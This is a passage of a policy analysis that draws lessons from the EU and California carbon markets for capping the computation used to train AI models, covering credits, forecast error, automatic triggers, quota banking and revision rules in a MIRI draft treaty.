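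A developer could most quickly use chips outside the agreement by renting them. A company with no quota left could hire a data centre in a country that had not signed, train its model there and bring it home. The draft limits this with a presumption that members will refuse to sell chips to outsiders, so the supply abroad should age and shrink unless a country can make its own. Renting would weaken the cap more than using an offset credit, because the data centre's owner would not even promise to use less computation itself.

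Credits for retired hardware would be an optional but obvious concession to chip owners. Suppose the rules allow a company one new chip for each old one it scraps. If it scraps 10,000 chips but would have kept only 2,000 of them running anyway, it earns 10,000 credits for a real reduction of 2,000 and ends up with 8,000 more working chips than under a fixed limit. If the rules count chips and ignore their speed, the company gains even more computing power because the new chips are faster. A manufacturer might even make cheap chips to scrap for credits, as some factories made extra HFC-23 to burn for credits.

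The MIRI draft contains one safeguard that such a scheme would need. It counts broken or surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could not claim to have retired a chip and keep using it. But establishing whether the owner would have scrapped the chip anyway would be as hard as establishing what an Indian wind farm's investors would have built without credits.

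## Design rules for compute caps drawn from the EU case

A government that caps computation has to decide how high to set the cap, whether developers may use anything in place of quota, how the cap will change, and what happens to unused quota. EU governments faced the same decisions about carbon before the recession and later revised most of them. The rules below for computation are inferences from the EU case, and the quotas in the examples are invented.

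### Forecast error

If forecasters in 2006 had tried a wider range of growth rates, governments would have had a warning, but they still would not have known which cap to choose. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) shows why in a study of California's carbon market that uses only data officials had before the market opened in 2013.

California limits the allowance price from both sides. The state does not auction allowances below a minimum price, which was $10.50 in 2013. It also holds a reserve of 122 million allowances that it sells only at higher prices, initially $40, $45 and $50. Between the minimum and the reserve prices, emissions can be brought into line with the cap only by cuts that the price itself causes.

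Borenstein and colleagues used data from 1990 to 2010 to estimate how emissions moved with driving, electricity generation, economic output and petrol prices, then simulated 1,000 possible futures. Before any new policies, total emissions over the market's first eight years averaged 2,463 million tonnes across the simulations, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 183 million. Raising the price from the minimum to the reserve's level would have cut emissions by only about 35 million tonnes.

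If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the price can absorb a difference of W tonnes, then the chance of landing in that range is at most about

0.4 × W ÷ σ = 0.4 × 35 ÷ 183 ≈ 8%

The full simulation produced nearly the same result. Borenstein and colleagues tried every cap from 2,000 to 3,000 million tonnes, and the highest chance of a price between the limits was 8.1 per cent. With the cap California had chosen, they estimated that chance at under 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance of a price at or near the minimum and a 4 per cent chance of a price in the reserve's range or above it. In the 21 auctions up to the end of 2017, the price averaged $0.67 above the minimum.

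California's cap was loose partly because other policies would cut emissions whatever the carbon price. Rules on cars and renewable power, together with offsets and changes in imported electricity, would cover about 300 million tonnes regardless of that price. Without the rules on cars and renewables, and with a stronger response to prices, the chance of a price between the lower and upper price limits rose to 8.3 per cent. Extending the market to 2030 raised it to 20 per cent. Borenstein and colleagues did not analyse other markets in detail, but Phase II fits the pattern. On Gloaguen and Alberola's figures, doubling the price would have cut emissions by at most 40 million tonnes, while emissions fell 891 million tonnes short of their 2008 level.

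AI forecasts are more uncertain than emissions forecasts. The standard deviation of California's forecast was about 7 per cent of the emissions expected over eight years. Training computation is estimated to grow four- to fivefold a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 125-fold in three years. Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from none to 50-fold. A total cap that relied on either forecast could miss by much more than the EU's did.

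One remedy is to set the limit below what developers already use, as the MIRI draft does by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a limit restrains developers even if the demand forecast is wrong, but it is harder to agree on because it forbids something companies already do.

A government setting a total cap could copy California's minimum price. In five auctions in 2016 and early 2017, the state could not sell all its allowances at that price, so fewer reached the market when demand was weak, without a vote. The European Commission objected in 2012 that a minimum price would make the carbon price a product of political decisions, and that one set too low would do nothing. California's reserve, which releases extra allowances when prices are high, is a poor model for computation because it would release extra quota just when developers most wanted to train large models.

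### Credits that depend on scarcity

The EU fixed its credit limit as a share of each installation's free allowances, so the limit stayed the same when emissions fell. California lets firms cover 8 per cent of their emissions with offsets, which raises the total they may emit by more than 8 per cent. With A allowances and a share s,

Maximum emissions = A ÷ (1 − s)

For California's 2,509 million allowances, this gives 2,727 million tonnes, 218 million more than the cap. Firms may use that margin in a recession as well as in a boom.

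In its 2012 report the Commission suggested another rule for the years after 2020. Firms would start with little or no access to credits and get more only after a strong and sustained rise in the allowance price. The Commission reasoned that the existing surplus could absorb short jumps in demand. The EU stopped accepting credits after 2020, so it never tested this rule.

Suppose a developer has a quota of 100 units a year, can buy cheap credits for 14 more, and wants only 60 units a year for two years. Under a fixed share, it uses 14 credits and 46 units of quota each year and has banked 108 units after two years. Under the conditional rule, the regulator releases no credits because quota is not scarce, and the developer banks 80. If the developer wants 150 units in the third year, it can get the 14 credits under either rule.

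Scarcity is hard to measure under a compute cap. A high carbon price means firms find it hard to stay within the cap. A high price for compute quota could also mean that better algorithms have made each unit of computation more useful. Releasing credits in response would then add computation when each unit could do the most. The case for accepting no credits is therefore stronger for a compute cap than for a carbon cap.

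A regulator could still favour some uses by reserving part of the quota for them. If it sets aside 20 of 100 units for approved medical models, the total stays at 100 however many models it approves. But a good medical project may have to wait if other approved projects have already used the 20 units.

### Ways of adjusting the cap

A slump leaves quota unused, while better algorithms let developers who use their full quota build more capable models with it, so the two need different corrections.

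| Rule | After a slump in demand | After better algorithms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cuts | Helps only by luck | Works if the forecast was right | Depends on a forecast |
| Cap tied to activity | Removes part of the surplus | No help | Rises in a boom |
| Trigger: unused quota | Works after a delay | No help | Use can stay full while capability rises |
| Trigger: quota price | Works | May loosen the cap | The price has several causes |
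| Trigger: measured efficiency | No help | Works after a delay | Disputed tests and hidden methods |
| Case-by-case votes | Works if a majority agrees | Works if a majority agrees | Slow and hard to predict |

**Scheduled cuts.** The EU's cap has fallen by a fixed amount each year since 2013, which lets firms plan. For computation, suppose the regulator divides the limit by c every year while algorithms become g times as efficient. After t years,

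Effective limit = starting limit × (g ÷ c)^t

If the regulator assumes a threefold gain and sets c at 3, the effective limit stays constant only if g is also 3. After three years, the effective limit is 30 per cent of its starting value if g is 2, eight times that value if g is 6, and about 150 times if g is 16.

If the EU had tied its cap to GDP, the 4.3 per cent fall in 2009 would have removed about 86 million allowances, roughly a third of the 240 million tonnes by which emissions fell. Industrial output would have been a better measure to tie the cap to. But a compute cap tied to the AI industry's growth would rise with the computing power it was supposed to limit.

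**Automatic triggers.** When the European Commission consulted on reform in 2013, supporters of a flexible supply of allowances seemed to prefer a rule that responded to verified emissions rather than to the price. The EU later adopted a reserve that follows this approach. A regulator that inspects data centres could count unused compute quota in much the same way, but the count would not reflect improvements in algorithms.

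*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a trigger to address that second problem. Regulators could lower the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. If the old record for some test score was 10^24 FLOP and a new model reached the same score with half as much, the regulator would halve the limit. The paper rejects performance tests as the main limit because they cannot cover every risk, but uses them to decide when the limit should change.

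The efficiency trigger gives developers a reason to hide better methods, since reporting one would lower their limit. The MIRI draft would make hiding harder by requiring developers to show inspectors their code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and to hand over copies of the trained model on request. But the draft also restricts these runs to an approved list of techniques, which gives a developer with a new one a second reason to hide it. A total compute cap would need one trigger for unused quota and another for efficiency, and the efficiency trigger would be much easier to cheat.

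### What discretion cost the EU in 2013

The EU had no automatic rule for correcting its surplus, so each correction needed a political decision. In July 2012 the Commission proposed delaying some auctions of Phase III allowances and asked lawmakers to confirm that it had the power to do so. That November it listed longer-term reforms, of which it expected only the permanent retirement of allowances to be relatively fast.

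On 16 April 2013 Parliament rejected the proposal by 334 votes to 315, with 63 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Greenhouse gas emission allowance trading* (2013). Opponents wanted deeper reform and feared that interfering with supply would undermine confidence in the scheme, according to a Parliament statement quoted by Out-Law News (2013). Some also worried about industry's competitiveness and household energy bills. Point Carbon analyst Stig Schjølset, quoted in Modern Power Systems, called the plan "politically dead" and thought any intervention before 2020 very unlikely.

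Less than three months later, on 3 July, the European Parliament backed an amended version by 344 votes to 311, with 46 abstentions. Under it, the Commission could change the auction timetable only once, in exceptional circumstances, and delay at most 900 million allowances. The Commission first had to show that industries facing foreign competition would not suffer a significant impact. On 10 December, Parliament voted 385 to 284 for a compromise with national governments, and final approval came in February 2014.

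The decision only delayed sales, but it took 19 months and unsettled the market. Koch, Grosjean and colleagues (2016), in *Politics matters*, measured how the price reacted to 29 announcements about the supply of allowances and found several sharp falls during the debate on delayed auctions. They thought that traders had lost confidence in the political support for reform. Garside (2015), in *Backloading failed to raise price expectations in EU ETS*, reports that the same study found daily price moves from −43 to +18 per cent. An allowance cost more than €6 when the plan emerged in 2012 and less when lawmakers approved it.

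The Commission said it meant only to slow the growth in supply, so a lower price does not prove the measure failed. The growing surplus was also pulling the price down. Still, the announcements should have raised the price if traders had believed them, and the close votes gave traders little reason to do so.

The same delay would do more damage to a compute cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit that took 19 months to change would permit almost six times as much effective compute by the end of that period. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would permit 17 times as much.

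Votes let lawmakers weigh effects that no formula covers, and the July conditions helped win over a majority. Lawmakers could use that judgement once, when they choose the adjustment rule, and leave the yearly changes to the rule.

### Banking, expiry and partial carry-over

The EU let allowances from the trial period expire but let firms bank those from Phase II. Banking kept some reward for firms that cut emissions during the slump, which matters in a carbon market because cleaner technology serves the market's purpose. Under a compute cap, a high quota price would reward developers for doing more with each unit of compute, and those efficiency gains would weaken the cap. The argument for letting developers bank unused quota is therefore weaker.

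A saved unit of computation can also do more as algorithms improve, while a tonne of CO2 does about the same damage in 2015 as in 2009. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a unit saved for two years does as much as nine units would have done when it was saved. To keep the effective size of the savings constant, the regulator would have to divide the number of saved units by three each year.

The next table uses the earlier example of a developer with a quota of 100 units who wanted 100, 60, 60, 150 and 150 units over five years.

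| Rule for unused quota | Savings at start of year 4 | Used in year 4 | Used in year 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expires | 0 | 100 | 100 | 420 |
| Carry over at most 10 units | 10 | 110 | 100 | 430 |
| Savings divided by 3 each year | 18 | 118 | 100 | 438 |
| Full banking | 80 | 150 | 130 | 500 |

Either form of partial carry-over lets a developer finish a delayed project but not save up for a much larger one. Full banking is even riskier if developers can trade. If ten developers each saved 80 units and one bought all the savings, it could use 900 units in a single year if it had the chips. A limit on each training run would still guard against this, so a total cap should not replace it.

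Quotas that expire can encourage waste. EU firms rushed to surrender industrial-gas credits before the 2013 deadline. A developer with 40 spare units in December would likewise have every reason to use them, since it has already paid for the chips. The rush could not push anyone above the yearly quota, but developers would use computation on runs they would not otherwise have thought worthwhile. Giving quotas different expiry dates through the year would spread out the rush. A small carry-over would reduce the waste further, and is probably the best compromise.

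### The case against frequent tightening

Investors need predictable rules. The Commission counted predictability among the main benefits of the EU's single declining cap, and opponents of delaying auctions also appealed to it. Borenstein and colleagues add that a market planned for decades faces more doubt about whether politicians will keep to the cap, and point to the cuts that Europe and the north-eastern United States made to theirs. For computing power, the harm from a cut depends on the type of limit. If a per-run limit fell by two-thirds, a company could still keep its chips busy with several smaller runs, whereas the same cut to its total quota would leave most of them idle.

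Frequent cuts to the cap could also drive states away. Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties that fixed a number, such as the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording. A fixed number also lets a government know what it is accepting when it signs. If the limit kept falling, a country behind in AI might suspect that each cut protected the leader's advantage.

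Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would still consider lowering the maximum size of an unmonitored group from 16 H100s to eight.

Measuring g is also a problem, because no one can check it the way independent verifiers can check a factory's tonnes of CO2. Published estimates differ so much that a government could cite research to support either no change or a drastic cut.

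Another objection is that a threshold may not need to fall as fast as algorithms improve. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators can use such limits, efficiency gains set only the maximum pace. The risk from a given capability also depends on how well society has adapted and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. If software companies had already fixed the flaws that a model could find, letting more developers train that kind of model would add less risk. Such changes could even justify raising the threshold.

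These objections favour fewer and more predictable cuts but do not justify a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. That is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equivalent model within the limit after one year. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would take about seven months. The draft relies on its research ban to prevent such gains. If the ban worked badly, reviewing the limit on the same date each year, under a rule published in advance, would preserve most of the certainty that investors and governments want.

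### How compute cap proposals provide for revision

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that regulators have the power to revise thresholds quickly. In the MIRI draft, a technical body run by a Director-General would learn about better algorithms by monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could propose new thresholds. It could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities, which gives some protection if the threshold is too high. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when the dangers had receded, and suggest conditions such as a record of several years of solving the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

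If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the thresholds, the size of unmonitored chip groups or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

This is much faster than the EU's 19 months, but after 30 days the outcome again depends on a political decision. If either government objected, the old, looser limit would return, even if better algorithms had made it ineffective. The draft could instead keep a tighter limit in force until both governments agreed to reverse it. But then either government might refuse to sign, because the other could hold it to a limit it had come to oppose.
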